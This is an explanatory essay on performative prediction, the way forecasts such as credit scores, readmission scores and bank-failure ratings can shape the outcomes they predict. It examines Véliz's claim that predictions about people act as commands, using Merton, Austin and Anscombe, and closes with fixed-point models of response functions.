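# Predictions as disguised orders: how forecasts about people shape the outcomes they describe

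## Predictive scores, and how a forecast can change what it forecasts

A predictive score is a number that a statistical model gives a person or a place, estimating the chance of some outcome, such as a borrower ceasing to pay, a patient returning to hospital or a burglary happening on a certain street. Lenders, insurers, employers, hospitals and police forces use these scores to decide whom to accept, what to charge and where to look. They usually present the scores as descriptions of what will probably happen anyway. In her 2026 book *Prophecy*, the philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that predictions about people work more like commands. Part of this dispute is about whether making a forecast and acting on it changes the outcome, a question much older than machine learning. Computer scientists call a prediction performative when it does, a term that *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic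 and colleagues, 2020) brought into the study of machine learning.

### From past data to a recorded outcome

Credit scores are the most familiar case. *What is a credit score?*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator of consumer lending, describes a credit score as a prediction of credit behaviour, such as how likely someone is to pay a loan back on time. The score usually depends on bill-paying history, unpaid debt, the age of the person's accounts, the share of available credit in use, and any recent foreclosure or bankruptcy. Most American credit scores run from 300 to 850, and higher is better. Researchers mostly discuss risk scores, which run the other way, so a high score means a high chance of default.

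An applicant wants to borrow $10,000 over three years, and the bank uses a model to estimate her risk of default. The model was built from the files of earlier borrowers, which record what the bank knew when each person applied and whether they later defaulted (coded 1) or repaid (coded 0). The developer, meaning the organisation that builds the model, looked for patterns connecting the two. The textbook chapter *Classification* writes the ideal result as r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), where X stands for the known features and Y for the outcome. This is the frequency of default among people with features x. The model gives the applicant a score of 8%, which estimates how often people with files like hers default and reflects nothing about her that is missing from her file.

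The bank needs a decision rule to turn a score into an action, such as making or refusing a loan. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the score to make decisions, whether or not it also built the model. Suppose the bank charges 7% interest for scores below 5% and 14% for scores from 5% to 10%, and declines applicants with scores above 10%. The applicant gets her loan at 14%, so she pays about $342 a month instead of the $309 she would pay at 7%.

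The score estimates a borrower's chance of default, but the 10% cut-off also depends on what the bank stands to gain or lose. If a repaid loan earns the bank $1,000 after costs and a failed one loses it $9,000, then the expected profit on a borrower whose chance of default is p equals 1,000(1 − p) − 9,000p, which is zero at p = 10%. A bank that loses only $4,000 on a failed loan breaks even at 20%, so it could lend to people whom the first bank would reject on the same scores. *Classification* makes the general point that the best threshold changes with the losses from the two possible errors.

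Three years later the bank marks the file 1 if the applicant fell, say, ninety days behind, and 0 if she did not. The file then joins the data for retraining, which means refitting the model on data gathered while an earlier version was in use. The bank declined someone who scored 12%, so it never learns whether that person would have fallen behind and has no outcome to add to the data.

*Classification* notes that the usual mathematical set-up for scoring assumes no action based on the features can influence the outcome. The chapter acknowledges that this assumption often fails in practice. For the applicant, the assumption would mean that her chance of default is the same at $342 a month as at $309.

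### Calibration and ranking accuracy

Developers and deployers commonly judge a score by two measures that are easy to confuse. One is calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed frequencies. Suppose a model gives ten borrowers a 10% chance of default and ten others a 40% chance, and one borrower in the first group and four in the second default. The model is perfectly calibrated, even though it did not identify which four in the second group would default.

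Ranking accuracy, or AUC ("area under the curve"), is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random person who has the outcome than to a random person who does not. Of the same twenty borrowers, five defaulted and fifteen repaid, which makes 75 possible pairs of one defaulter and one repayer. The defaulter has the higher score in 36 pairs, the lower score in 6, and the same score in 33. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is (36 + 16.5) / 75, or 0.70. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1.

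A score can do well on ranking and badly on calibration, or the reverse. If every score is halved, to 5% and 20%, the ranking measure stays at 0.70, but twice as many people default as the model predicted. If all twenty borrowers get a score of 25%, calibration is perfect, since five in twenty default, but the ranking is worthless. Both measures only compare scores with recorded outcomes, so they don't show how those outcomes came about.

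### Rain, traffic and default

A forecast of rain may lead people to carry umbrellas, farmers to hurry the harvest, and umpires to call off a match, but none of this changes whether it rains. Such a forecast is neutral, meaning that making and using it doesn't affect the outcome. Long-range forecasts can be an exception. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) points out that climate forecasts shape policies that affect later weather.

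A forecast can also be self-negating, meaning that it makes its own outcome less likely. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), gives the example of a navigation service that predicts light traffic on a route. Drivers switch to the route and fill it. A driver stuck in the resulting jam would call the forecast wrong, although it may have been a good estimate of what traffic would have been if nobody had published it.

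In many settings, the purpose of a forecast is to help people prevent the outcome it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes hospitals that estimate which patients are likely to return soon after discharge. A high score prompts follow-up care, and if the care works, the patient stays at home. *Social Prediction*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, applies the same reasoning to early-warning scores in schools, whose predictions should turn out wrong if they lead to useful help. Judging such a system only by whether its warnings came true would count successful interventions as errors.

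With default the effect can run the other way. Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that estimates an elevated risk, charges a high interest rate because of it, and so makes default more likely. That is a self-fulfilling prediction, one that makes its own outcome more likely. Suppose that among people with the applicant's features 8 in 100 would default at 7% interest and 11 in 100 at 14%. Her score of 8% was then right about a loan the bank did not offer her and too low for the loan it did. If the bank retrains on what it observes, the next applicant with the same file scores 11%, which is above the cut-off, and the bank declines. From then on it collects no outcomes for such people at all. (Whether cycles of this kind settle down is a question for the mathematics of fixed points, meaning forecasts that remain correct after people have acted on them.)

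The numbers in that story are invented, and Perdomo and colleagues offer the loan as a simplified example, without measuring how interest affects default. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) drew on the credit records of 301,536 people and found that those with better credit scores fell seriously behind less often, paid lower interest and were refused less often. The same pattern could appear whether interest rates had a large effect on default or none. The effect is hard to isolate because the applicant's thin savings can lead to default in two ways. They strain her budget whatever the bank does, and they also raise her risk score, which raises her payments. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) draws the same structure as a causal diagram, in which features affect the outcome both directly and through the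 prediction.

Whether a forecast is neutral depends on what people do with it as well as on its subject. A default score that an analyst computes but never shares or uses is as neutral as a forecast of rain. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that in 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no causal power, from public ones, which can alter events. A score the applicant never sees is still not private in this sense if the bank has used it to set her interest rate.

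### Three routes from forecast to outcome

A forecast can affect its outcome when the person it concerns learns of it, or of how the model works, and behaves differently. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), another survey, mentions customers who change their financial features to game a model of credit risk. An applicant who reads that heavy use of available credit counts against her might pay down a card before she applies. Paying from income probably makes her a safer borrower, but if she borrows the money from her sister, her score improves while her risk stays the same.

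A forecast can also change the outcome through the decision-maker, even if the scored person does not know the forecast exists. The higher interest rate is one example. Fybish and Susnjak describe a starker one, in which a model predicts that a patient will very probably die, the clinical team withdraws life-saving treatment in favour of supportive care, and the patient dies.

A forecast can also change who is watched, and therefore what gets recorded. Suppose two districts have 100 offences each, and police record 30% of offences in places they patrol heavily and 10% elsewhere. If a forecast sends the patrols to one district, the records will show 30 offences there and 10 in the other. A model trained on those records will rate the patrolled district as three times as dangerous, although nobody's conduct has changed. Perdomo and colleagues mention that sending police where a model predicts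 crime may also deter some of it. If offences in the patrolled district fall from 100 to 80, the police will still record 24 of them, against 10 in the other district, so the forecast will appear to have come true even though crime has fallen.

Whether such a forecast counts as self-fulfilling depends on what it predicted. It raised the number of recorded offences but lowered the number of actual offences. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, the sociologist Michael Biggs (2011) insists that the person or thing must really become what the forecaster believed. A forecaster who merely comes to see it that way has shown confirmation bias. A similar problem arises in lending. Fybish and Susnjak note that a lender that decides by model may end up with data on approved loans only, so the model's past decisions determine which cases it can learn from. Apart from the missing loan, a refusal may change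 nothing in the applicant's life, but the lender's data will not include what happens to that person afterwards.

These routes can act together on one person. A borrower might tidy up her accounts to improve her score but still pay more interest because the improvement was too small. The bank might then monitor her more closely because it considers her a risk, and so notice a late payment it would otherwise have missed.

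### Morgenstern's forecasts and Merton's bank

Scholars first developed this worry in economics. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, published a thesis against the economic forecasting then in fashion. As Robert Leonard (2010) summarises the argument in *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory*, an astronomer's prediction has no effect on the stars, but an economist's prediction creates expectations among consumers, whose reactions make the forecast false. Morgenstern wrote that a forecast must come true, "otherwise it is entirely worthless", in the translation that Lenel, Köster and Fritsche (2020) give in the introduction to *Futures Past*, a history of economic forecasting. They cite the same part of his book for the opposite danger, that a forecast may create the conditions of its own fulfilment. The two readings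 are compatible, since a published forecast of recession could frighten firms into cutting investment or push a government into preventing the slump. But in the 1950s Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that under certain conditions forecasters can allow for the effect of a public forecast and still be right.

The phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from the American sociologist Robert K. Merton. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) tells a parable, set in 1932, about a sound bank, the Last National, whose depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent. They rush to withdraw their money, and the run makes the bank insolvent. Merton contrasted this with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which do not alter its orbit. He defined the self-fulfilling prophecy as a false picture of a situation that leads people to act in a way that makes it true.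 He noted that the outcome then hides the original error, because "the prophet will cite the actual course of events as proof". In a footnote he named the opposite case the "suicidal prophecy" and set it aside.

Merton was writing mainly about racial discrimination. White trade unionists of his day kept Black workers out of their unions, claiming that Black workers broke strikes. Shut out of the unions and of most jobs, many Black workers had little choice but to work for employers facing a strike, and the unionists then cited this strikebreaking as evidence for their claim. Merton argued that exclusion came first because Black strikebreakers had almost disappeared from industries whose unions had admitted Black members. This comparison is only suggestive, since the unions that admitted Black workers may have differed from the others in other ways.

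Biggs proposes a stricter test, which asks what would have happened if the belief had been different. For example, would a gifted pupil have done worse if the teacher had thought the pupil mediocre? He doubts that all of Merton's cases pass. White officials who underfunded Black schools said that Black children were less able, but Biggs suspects that this belief was largely an excuse for hatred and fear. If so, correcting it would not have increased the funding.

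Biggs also keeps a condition he finds implicit in Merton: at least some of the people involved must misunderstand what is happening and think the belief merely reflects the facts. The modern definition of a performative prediction drops that condition, along with Merton's requirement that the prophecy start out false. A bank's score that helps to cause a default can therefore count as performative even if it was an accurate estimate when the bank computed it, and even if everyone at the bank knows that more expensive loans are harder to repay.

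## The argument that predictions are orders

In *AI is the new Oracle of Delphi. That's bad news* (Véliz, 2026), an essay for The Economist, Véliz argues that a predictive system's output sounds like a description of the world but implicitly tells people what to do. She calls predictions "closer to commands than descriptions". SuperSummary's *Prophecy*, a study guide to her book, reports that she regards the chapter on this claim as the core of her argument.

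In Warburton's interview *The best books on Prophecy* (2026), Véliz says that anyone who claims there will soon be no jobs for computer scientists is implicitly telling the listener not to study computer science. On her account, a technology executive who announces that everyone will soon use a certain product is urging people to buy it. In the podcast interview *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (McBrien, Véliz and Patja, 2026), she also says that a person who forecasts rain is really saying "Take your umbrella", or telling the listener to cancel or postpone an event.

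### Véliz's argument step by step

Véliz doesn't number her premises, but her essay and interviews support this reconstruction:

1. A statement about the future is never a fact, because facts belong to the past and the present.
2. Predictions still have the grammar of descriptions, so people easily mistake them for facts.
3. A prediction implies what its hearers should do.
4. When hearers believe a prediction and act on it, they are obeying it.
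5. When a prediction is about people, this obedience tends to make it come true.

She concludes that predictions about people are closer to commands than to descriptions. She therefore thinks that judging their accuracy isn't enough, and that societies should also decide who may make them, about whom, and for what purposes.

The claim that there are no facts about the future has drawn the sharpest criticism. In *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026), a hostile review of the book in *The Philosopher*, Martin Cohen objects that two plus two will still equal four tomorrow, and that the sun will rise in the east unless something drastic happens to the solar system. The arithmetic is a poor counterexample because it isn't about tomorrow in particular, but the sunrise is a better one.

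Véliz could give up this premise without weakening her argument much. Even if she is right that no statement about the future is true yet, a guess that a coin will land heads isn't an order. The premise is more useful as a warning about how people read scores. If the records are right, a default score of 12% is a fact about earlier borrowers with similar files, and the bank assumes that the next such borrower will resemble them. Staff who read "12%" as already true of the applicant overlook that assumption.

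The rest of the argument depends on what it means to tell someone to do something, and on whether acting on a belief counts as obeying. Véliz uses ideas from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin to address these questions.

### Austin on statements, verdicts and orders

In his 1955 Harvard lectures, published as *How to do things with Words*, Austin studied what people do when they speak. He began by contrasting statements, which report facts, with utterances that perform an action, such as "I do" at a wedding. He later abandoned the contrast, because stating a fact is also an action. He instead distinguished three acts that a speaker can perform with a single sentence.

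Suppose a neighbour tells a man on a ladder, "That ladder is going to slip." Her locutionary act is saying words with a certain meaning about a certain ladder. Her illocutionary act is warning him, which she does in saying those words. If he takes fright and climbs down, she has also frightened him and got him down, and these are perlocutionary acts, which she performs by having an effect on him. Austin gave a rough test for distinguishing a warning from its effects. A speaker can warn someone by saying "I warn you that the ladder will slip", but cannot convince someone just by saying "I convince you that it will slip".

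Véliz tells McBrien that Austin's main argument was that some sentences act in the world instead of describing it. Austin started with that view, but he ended up treating describing as another thing that speakers do. Calling a prediction a speech act therefore doesn't make it any more like a command. The philosopher Fabrizio Cariani treats predicting as a speech act in its own right, which speakers can perform by saying "I predict that". Véliz needs to show that people who predict are also, or instead, giving orders.

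The words alone can't settle whether a sentence is a prediction or an order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction, a command or a threat. A colleague who says it after noticing that the trains are improving would be predicting, but a manager who says it to someone who has been late all week is probably commanding or threatening.

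Two of Austin's five classes of illocutionary acts are relevant here. Verdictives are findings, based on evidence or reasons, about something that is hard to be certain of. His examples include estimating, grading, ranking, rating and diagnosing, so a credit score closely fits this class. Exercitives are exercises of power or influence, such as ordering, appointing and sentencing. Austin described them as decisions about how things shall be, rather than judgments about how they are.

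An umpire's call shows how close a verdict can come to an order. When a cricket umpire gives a batsman out, the batsman is out, even if the replay shows that he never touched the ball. The call changes the game because of the umpire's office, much as an order would, but it is still a verdict because spectators can sensibly say that the umpire got it wrong. In *Prophecy*, a podcast conversation between Véliz and Green (2026), Véliz says that predicting an individual's future creates "a verdict, a sentence". Austin used those two words for different acts. A jury reaches a verdict of guilty on the evidence, and the judge then chooses the sentence, which could be two years or five.

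Austin's classes give Véliz's argument some support, because Austin put warning, advising and urging among the exercitives, along with ordering. Someone who says "It's going to rain" to a friend leaving without a coat is probably warning her, so the remark belongs to the same broad class as a command. But the friend can ignore the warning without disobeying anyone.

Austin is less helpful on obedience. He noted that giving plain information nearly always affects what people do, and that such effects "will not prevent a constative utterance from being true or false" ("constative" was his word for a statement of fact). A depositor who hears an economist say that his bank is about to fail may withdraw his savings because he believes her and wants to keep his money. He would be obeying her only if he withdrew them because she had told him to. In her fourth premise, Véliz treats acting on a belief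 and obeying as the same thing.

### Anscombe's doctor and the shopping list

Better support for Véliz comes from Elizabeth Anscombe, a philosopher who worked at Oxford alongside Austin. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) used "prediction" broadly enough to include orders and expressions of intention as well as estimates of the future. Her example is a doctor who says to a patient, in front of a nurse, "Nurse will take you to the operating theatre." The doctor is telling the patient what is about to happen and giving the nurse an order, not estimating what the nurse will do from her past behaviour.

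The doctor's sentence grammatically describes the future and is also a command, so Véliz is right that a sentence can be both. The same words could be just an estimate if they came from a man in the next bed who had been watching the nurse all morning. Anscombe distinguished estimates from intentions by how they are justified. If asked why he thinks the nurse will take the patient, the man would cite evidence, such as what she did with the last three patients. The doctor would give a reason for the nurse to take him, perhaps that the surgeon is ready.

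Anscombe's other example concerns a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If all goes well, the two lists match. Suppose both lists include butter, but the man bought margarine. The shopper made a mistake in what he bought and should go back for butter, while the detective made a mistake in his record and should correct it. Philosophers now call this difference direction of fit, meaning whether the words should match the world or the world should match the words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes predictions with the detective's list and commands with the shopping list, which is the opposite of Véliz's slogan.

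An organisation can call a number a prediction but use it as a target. One way to tell is to see what it tries to change when the outcome differs from the forecast. Suppose a firm forecasts sales of 1,000 bicycles in March and sells 800. If the managers respond by lowering the April forecast, they were using the number as an estimate, but if they keep the number and reprimand the sales team, they were using it as a target. The same test applies to an executive who says that everyone will soon use his product. If sales disappoint, he might admit that he misjudged demand, or he might repeat the forecast and double the advertising.

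The test is inconclusive if managers revise the forecast and also reprimand the team. A probability is harder to test than a sales figure, because one borrower who repays doesn't contradict a 12% chance of default. The test also requires somebody to notice that the outcome differed from the prediction, which isn't always possible with scores.

### "12% chance of default" and "decline above 10%"

Suppose the bank's model gives an applicant a 12% chance of default, and the bank's rule is to decline anyone above 10%. The score and the rule together produce a refusal, so the question is which of them is the order.

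The score can be wrong in the way the detective's list can. If the bank lends to 1,000 people with scores of 12%, it should expect about 120 defaults. If 150 default, the bank adjusts the model rather than blaming the borrowers. But if a loan officer breaks the rule and lends to the applicant anyway, her manager will cancel the loan or speak to the officer. The bank may later raise its cut-off to 15% because its costs have fallen, but that would be a new decision, and the officer would still have broken the old rule.

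So the order lies in the decision rule, which the bank gives to its staff or builds into its software. The bank doesn't give that order to the applicant. If it lent to her at a high interest rate and she then defaulted, she would not be obeying the prediction, because the bank's only instruction to her was to repay. Véliz's premise about obedience fits the executive's customers much better than it fits borrowers, because the executive is urging the same people the forecast is about, whereas in lending the staff follow an order that affects the borrower.

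This division is less tidy in practice. Many loan officers never see "12%". Their screen shows "decline", or a developer has already sorted applicants into "low risk" and "high risk" before the bank receives the results. Like the doctor's sentence, such a label both informs and directs. People should then be able to correct the estimate and the instruction separately. A manager can quickly spot an officer who overrides the screen, but the bank collects no outcomes for the people it declines, so it can't discover whether their scores were too high. Véliz makes a related complaint, that self-fulfilling predictions produce no error signal.

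That is a more defensible version of her thesis. A score starts as an estimate and comes to work like an order to the extent that its users enforce it and can't, or won't, correct it. Whether this has happened at a particular bank depends on its procedures, such as whether it approves a few applicants above the cut-off to see how they do.

Exam grades are an extreme case. When the pandemic stopped students in the UK from sitting their exams, the government used an algorithm to predict what their grades would have been. No exam could show that a predicted grade was wrong, and the prediction was going to serve as the grade. Like the umpire's call, it was supposed to be accurate but would count whether or not it was. The government backed down and changed the grades after protests, which Véliz recalls to McBrien as an early public revolt against an algorithm.

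### Directing people and changing outcomes

"Predictions are commands" joins two claims. One is that predictions have directive force, meaning that they tell someone what to do, whatever their grammar. The other is that predictions cause the outcomes they describe. Either can be true without the other, as these cases show:

| Prediction | Whom it directs | Effect on its own outcome |
|---|---|---|
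| A radio forecast of rain | Listeners, loosely | None |
| A default score that the bank files away unused | Nobody | None |
| A secret default score that raises a borrower's interest rate | The bank's staff, through the decision rule | Default becomes more likely, if the higher payments strain the borrower |
| A gloomy prognosis that keeps a patient awake with worry | Nobody | Illness may become more likely |
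| "This bank is about to fail", said to its depositors | Depositors, by implication | Failure becomes more likely |

The secret score matters most for lending. It can't be an order to the borrower, since she doesn't know about it, but the higher payments may still push her into default. The grammar or hidden meaning of "12%" wouldn't explain that effect.

A directive prediction can also backfire. In *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, a summary of her own book, Véliz recalls that Muhammad Ali predicted an easy win over Joe Frazier before their 1971 heavyweight title fight. She says that Ali was trying to intimidate Frazier, but instead motivated him to fight harder than ever and win. Nobody can tell from one fight whether Frazier would have won anyway. But if she is right, Ali used the prediction to get a result, much as people use commands, and it helped bring about the opposite.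 Her general claim that social predictions bend reality towards themselves needs to allow for cases like this.

A recent typology helps to sort the causal claims. The philosopher Jakob Ortmann, in *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?*, distinguishes three kinds of performativity, each a narrower group within the one before. He is writing about scientific claims and models, but his definitions apply easily to scores:

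- Generic performativity means that making or spreading a claim has some effect on the world. When astronomers announced that Pluto was not a planet, publishers had to change their textbooks, but nothing happened to Pluto.
- Reflexive performativity means that the claim affects the thing it is about, in a way that makes the claim more or less accurate. An economist who says that a bank is unstable may start a run that makes it so.
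- Constitutive performativity means that the utterance creates the very thing it refers to. A minister who says "I resign!" has resigned by saying it.

A performative prediction, as computer scientists use the term, is reflexive. The rain forecast is only generic, since it affects whether people carry umbrellas but not whether it rains. Ortmann's main point is that his typology cuts across the classification of speech acts. An assertion can be reflexive without becoming an order, because reflexivity depends on what happens afterwards, not on the kind of speech act the speaker performed. The economist in his example made an ordinary assertion, and the depositors understood it as one and decided for themselves to withdraw their money.

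Ortmann also insists on asking what a claim is about. When a doctor tells a patient that he will live longer if he exercises, the statement stays true or false whether or not he takes up running. Her advice may change his life without changing the link between exercise and health, so Ortmann counts it as generic.

Credit scores are often ambiguous on this point. A score of 8% might mean "8 in 100 such borrowers would default if charged 7% interest". Charging the applicant 14% doesn't make that false, so the score is not reflexive, even if the higher payments ruin her. But if the score means "8 in 100 such borrowers will default", with no condition attached, charging them all 14% can make it false. The score of the applicant the bank declined is ambiguous in the same way. If 12% is her chance of defaulting if the bank lends to her, a refusal can't make the prediction come true, since she can't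 default on a loan she never received. But if the score is a general forecast that she will get into financial trouble, refusing her credit might help it come true. Véliz has this second reading in mind when she writes that a bleak financial forecast can push someone further into disadvantage by causing them to be denied credit.

Developers seldom state the condition that a prediction depends on. To find out whether its scores are self-fulfilling, a bank would first have to decide what they predict.

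### Objections and replies

Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education site at the University of Texas, found the book worthwhile but less tight than Véliz's last one. Its review lists self-fulfilling prophecy among the well-known complaints about AI. That seems fair, because sociologists since Merton have discussed the claim that predictions can cause the outcomes they describe. Véliz's comparison of predictions to commands is more distinctive, and it is open to several objections.

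Orders usually require someone with authority who intends to give them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a passer-by who declares a ship named has not named it. It also argues that a remark can carry an indirect request only if the speaker intends one and the audience can tell. By that standard, "It's going to rain" means "take your umbrella" when a mother says it to her son at the door. A meteorologist on the radio probably isn't telling anyone to take an umbrella, since the same forecast reaches farmers who have been hoping for rain. A statistical model has no authority and, on the usual view, no intentions.

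Véliz can reply that the bank has authority over its staff and intends them to follow the score. She tells McBrien that human beings are the responsible agents and that saying "it was the algorithm" is a way of avoiding accountability. This answers the objection for decisions made inside an organisation, though it makes the bank the source of the order. The reply works less well for people outside the organisation. McBrien asks whether a prediction has more power when it comes from someone people already believe, and Véliz agrees, giving the example of a financial agency whose gloomy statement about a country makes investors flee. But the agency has authority only in the sense that an expert does. Investors trust its judgement, and those who keep their money in the country have not disobeyed it.

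Another objection is that only the decision rule is an order, not the prediction it uses. For example, banks with different cut-offs may make different decisions about an applicant with the same score.

Véliz is right that banks buy scores in order to act on them. Austin observed that giving a verdict commits people to acting consistently with it, as a jury's finding may commit a court to awarding damages. A bank that believes the 12% estimate and knows that it loses money above 10% has little left to decide. But somebody chose to make profit the test, and somebody estimated the losses. Véliz writes in her essay that AI has the political function of "dressing up contestable value-laden decisions as facts", and this describes the loan better than her claim that predictions are commands. When the bank tells the applicant that it declined her because of her credit score, it leaves out the cut-off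 it chose, and so uses the score to hide its own order.

The thesis also risks being trivial. Almost any useful statement guides action. "The milk is sour" discourages people from drinking it, and "It is raining" is as good a reason to take an umbrella as "It will rain". If guiding action is enough to make a statement a veiled command, then descriptions of the present are veiled commands too, and Véliz has not identified anything special about predictions.

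One way to avoid this is to treat directive force as a matter of degree, measured by how much choice a statement leaves its audience. A rain forecast leaves listeners free to choose, and Véliz herself reads three different instructions into it. A loan officer whose screen shows "decline" may have no choice. An officer who sees "12%" and may approve the loan, but must write a justification if she does, falls in between. On this view, a score's directive force comes largely from the penalties and paperwork attached to it, which an investigator could examine.

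Véliz's exceptions suggest a different answer. She tells McBrien that she couldn't live without her weather app, and that predicting how molecules will interact is a brilliant use of AI, because scientists then test the promising ones in the laboratory. She tells Green that predictions about populations are acceptable for purposes such as public health and supply chains, provided people remember their limits. She opposes predicting particular individuals' futures in order to grant or refuse them opportunities. Her reason for treating weather differently is that predictions about things don't affect those things.

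This is hard to reconcile with her account of rain. If a rain forecast is a veiled command and is also harmless, then being a veiled command can't be what makes a prediction harmful. She exempts weather for a causal reason, so her moral objection depends mostly on the causal claim. But the distinctions she draws between predictions don't quite match that claim. Ortmann discusses epidemic models, in which the number of infections depends on how many people follow the rules. A frightening projection about a whole population may persuade more people to comply and so prove too high, while a default score about one person changes nothing if nobody uses it. Cohen also complains that she uses statistics freely in the book herself, for example to point out that most books sell hardly any copies.

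People made predictions about one another long before they had computers. A loan officer who thinks "he won't pay this back" is predicting, and a bank that refused to predict could hardly lend. Véliz's criticism covers human forecasters too. She tells McBrien that legal insurers in the UK will fund a case only if they think it has at least a 51% chance of success, so wrongdoers can escape most claims by making the claimant slightly unlikely to win. She would prefer institutions to use clear criteria that people can contest.

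Suppose the bank replaced its model with a published rule, "We decline anyone who missed three payments last year." An applicant could use her statements to show that she had missed only two. That is an advantage over an unexplained 12%. But the bank would have picked missed payments because they tend to precede default, so the rule is a simpler form of prediction. Véliz also overstates the contrast when she says that nobody can argue against a prediction because it can't be verified or falsified. The applicant can show that the model used the wrong income, and an auditor can count the defaults among borrowers who received loans at the same score.

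The applicant can't prove that she herself would have repaid, and she couldn't prove it to a sceptical loan officer either. But if an officer refused her, she could try another bank, where a different officer might judge her differently. If every bank buys the same score and sets a similar cut-off, the second bank will refuse her too. Véliz raises the same worry about employers that use similar hiring software.

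## Mathematical models of forecasts that change outcomes

A lender whose scores affect its borrowers can still ask whether any score would be accurate after the lender acted on it. Economists answered a simple version of this question in 1954. If ŷ is a published forecast and y is the outcome that follows, both expressed as fractions between 0 and 1, the response function R gives the outcome for every possible forecast, so y = R(ŷ). When the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, as with a forecast of rain, R is flat. A forecast comes true if R(ŷ) = ŷ, which means that ŷ is a fixed point of R.

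In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani considered a published price forecast that changes the price by changing what suppliers expect. In a separate paper that year, Herbert Simon considered election forecasts, which may attract voters to the front runner or to the underdog. Both papers proved that at least one correct public forecast exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast can't cause a sudden large change in the outcome.

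When the forecast is a single number, the proof can be done with a drawing, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner adapt from Simon. The drawing is a square with forecasts along the bottom, outcomes up the side, and a diagonal line where the two are equal. The curve for R starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. If the curve has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true.

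This answers Morgenstern's claim that public economic forecasts must fail in principle, but it doesn't much help a working forecaster. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that finding the right forecast requires knowing R, including how far people will believe what they hear, so a correct forecast may exist without anyone ever discovering it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, narrowed the theorem by showing that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data.

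### Four response functions

Suppose a lender gives the same forecast to a group of similar borrowers and charges them more interest when the forecast is higher. At the lowest interest rate, 5% of them would default, and each extra percentage point in the forecast adds half a point to the default rate, so a forecast ŷ produces a default rate of R(ŷ) = 0.05 + 0.5ŷ. The lender forecasts 5% and sees 7.5% default. It retrains, forecasts 7.5% and sees 8.75% default. The gap between the forecast and the default rate halves with each retraining, and the forecast settles at 10%, where it matches the default rate. The lender is now perfectly calibrated, although its own forecast causes half of the defaults.

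A hospital that gives more follow-up care to patients with higher scores might have a return rate of R(ŷ) = 0.30 − 0.5ŷ, where ŷ is the forecast. Without any follow-up, 30% of these patients would return. If the hospital forecasts 30%, only 15% come back. If it then forecasts 15%, it provides less care and 22.5% come back. A forecast of 22.5% leads to 18.75%, and with further updates the forecast settles at 20%. That forecast is correct, even though it partly defeats itself by prompting care that prevents a third of the returns. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, concludes that most self-defeating public predictions have at least one correct version of this kind.

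Suppose a school tutors a group of pupils only if their forecast risk of dropping out is 50% or more, and that 40% drop out with tutoring and 60% without it. Any forecast below 50% then leads to a 60% dropout rate, and any forecast of 50% or more leads to 40%. No forecast comes true, so the graph of R, the dropout rate that follows each forecast, jumps over the diagonal where forecast and outcome are equal. If the school keeps retraining its model on the latest dropout rate, its forecasts will alternate between 60% and 40% indefinitely.

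Decision rules with a cut-off, such as "decline above 10%", can easily produce jumps. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites critics who think the 1954 theorem rarely applies because smooth reactions are so unrealistic. That seems too strong, since thousands of people with different breaking points can produce a smooth overall reaction even if each of them changes course abruptly. The school could also remove the jump by offering tutoring hours in proportion to the score. If that made R(ŷ) = 0.6 − 0.2ŷ, a forecast of 50% would come true.

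The most troubling case is an upward jump, where a higher forecast makes the outcome more likely. Suppose a rating agency publishes the chance that a bank will fail. If the published figure is below 50%, depositors leave their money in the bank and the chance of failure is 20%. If it is 50% or higher, they withdraw their money and the chance of failure is 80%. Forecasts of 20% and 80% would both be correct, so the agency determines the bank's chance of failure by choosing which one to publish.

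The agency's forecast is the closest to an order in these models. The lender and the hospital each have only one correct forecast, so wanting to be right determines what they should say. The agency would be right whether it published 80% or 20%. It couldn't justify publishing 80% just by citing evidence about the bank, because the same evidence supports 20%. It would also need a reason for letting the bank fail, much as Anscombe's doctor needs a reason for the nurse to take the patient to the operating theatre.

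But the depositors aren't obeying anyone, and the agency may not know that it has a choice of forecasts. If it forecasts a 20% chance of failure and banks like this one fail 20% of the time, it can't tell from its records that a forecast of 80% would also have been accurate.

Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers"; bank runs are the typical example. People who do the opposite of what they expect from others are "hermits", such as drivers avoiding a traffic jam. In Palacio-Vera's model, a group of only trackers who fully believe a public forecast can make it come true, even if the forecaster couldn't have made a correct private one.

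When a response function has two correct forecasts, an arbitrary forecast can fulfil itself, but the model doesn't show how many banks or currencies this applies to. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) lists several economists who have argued that currency crises can be self-fulfilling, but also quotes Paul Krugman's view that the crises of the 1990s make a weaker case for this than some researchers have claimed.

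### Retraining, learning and steering

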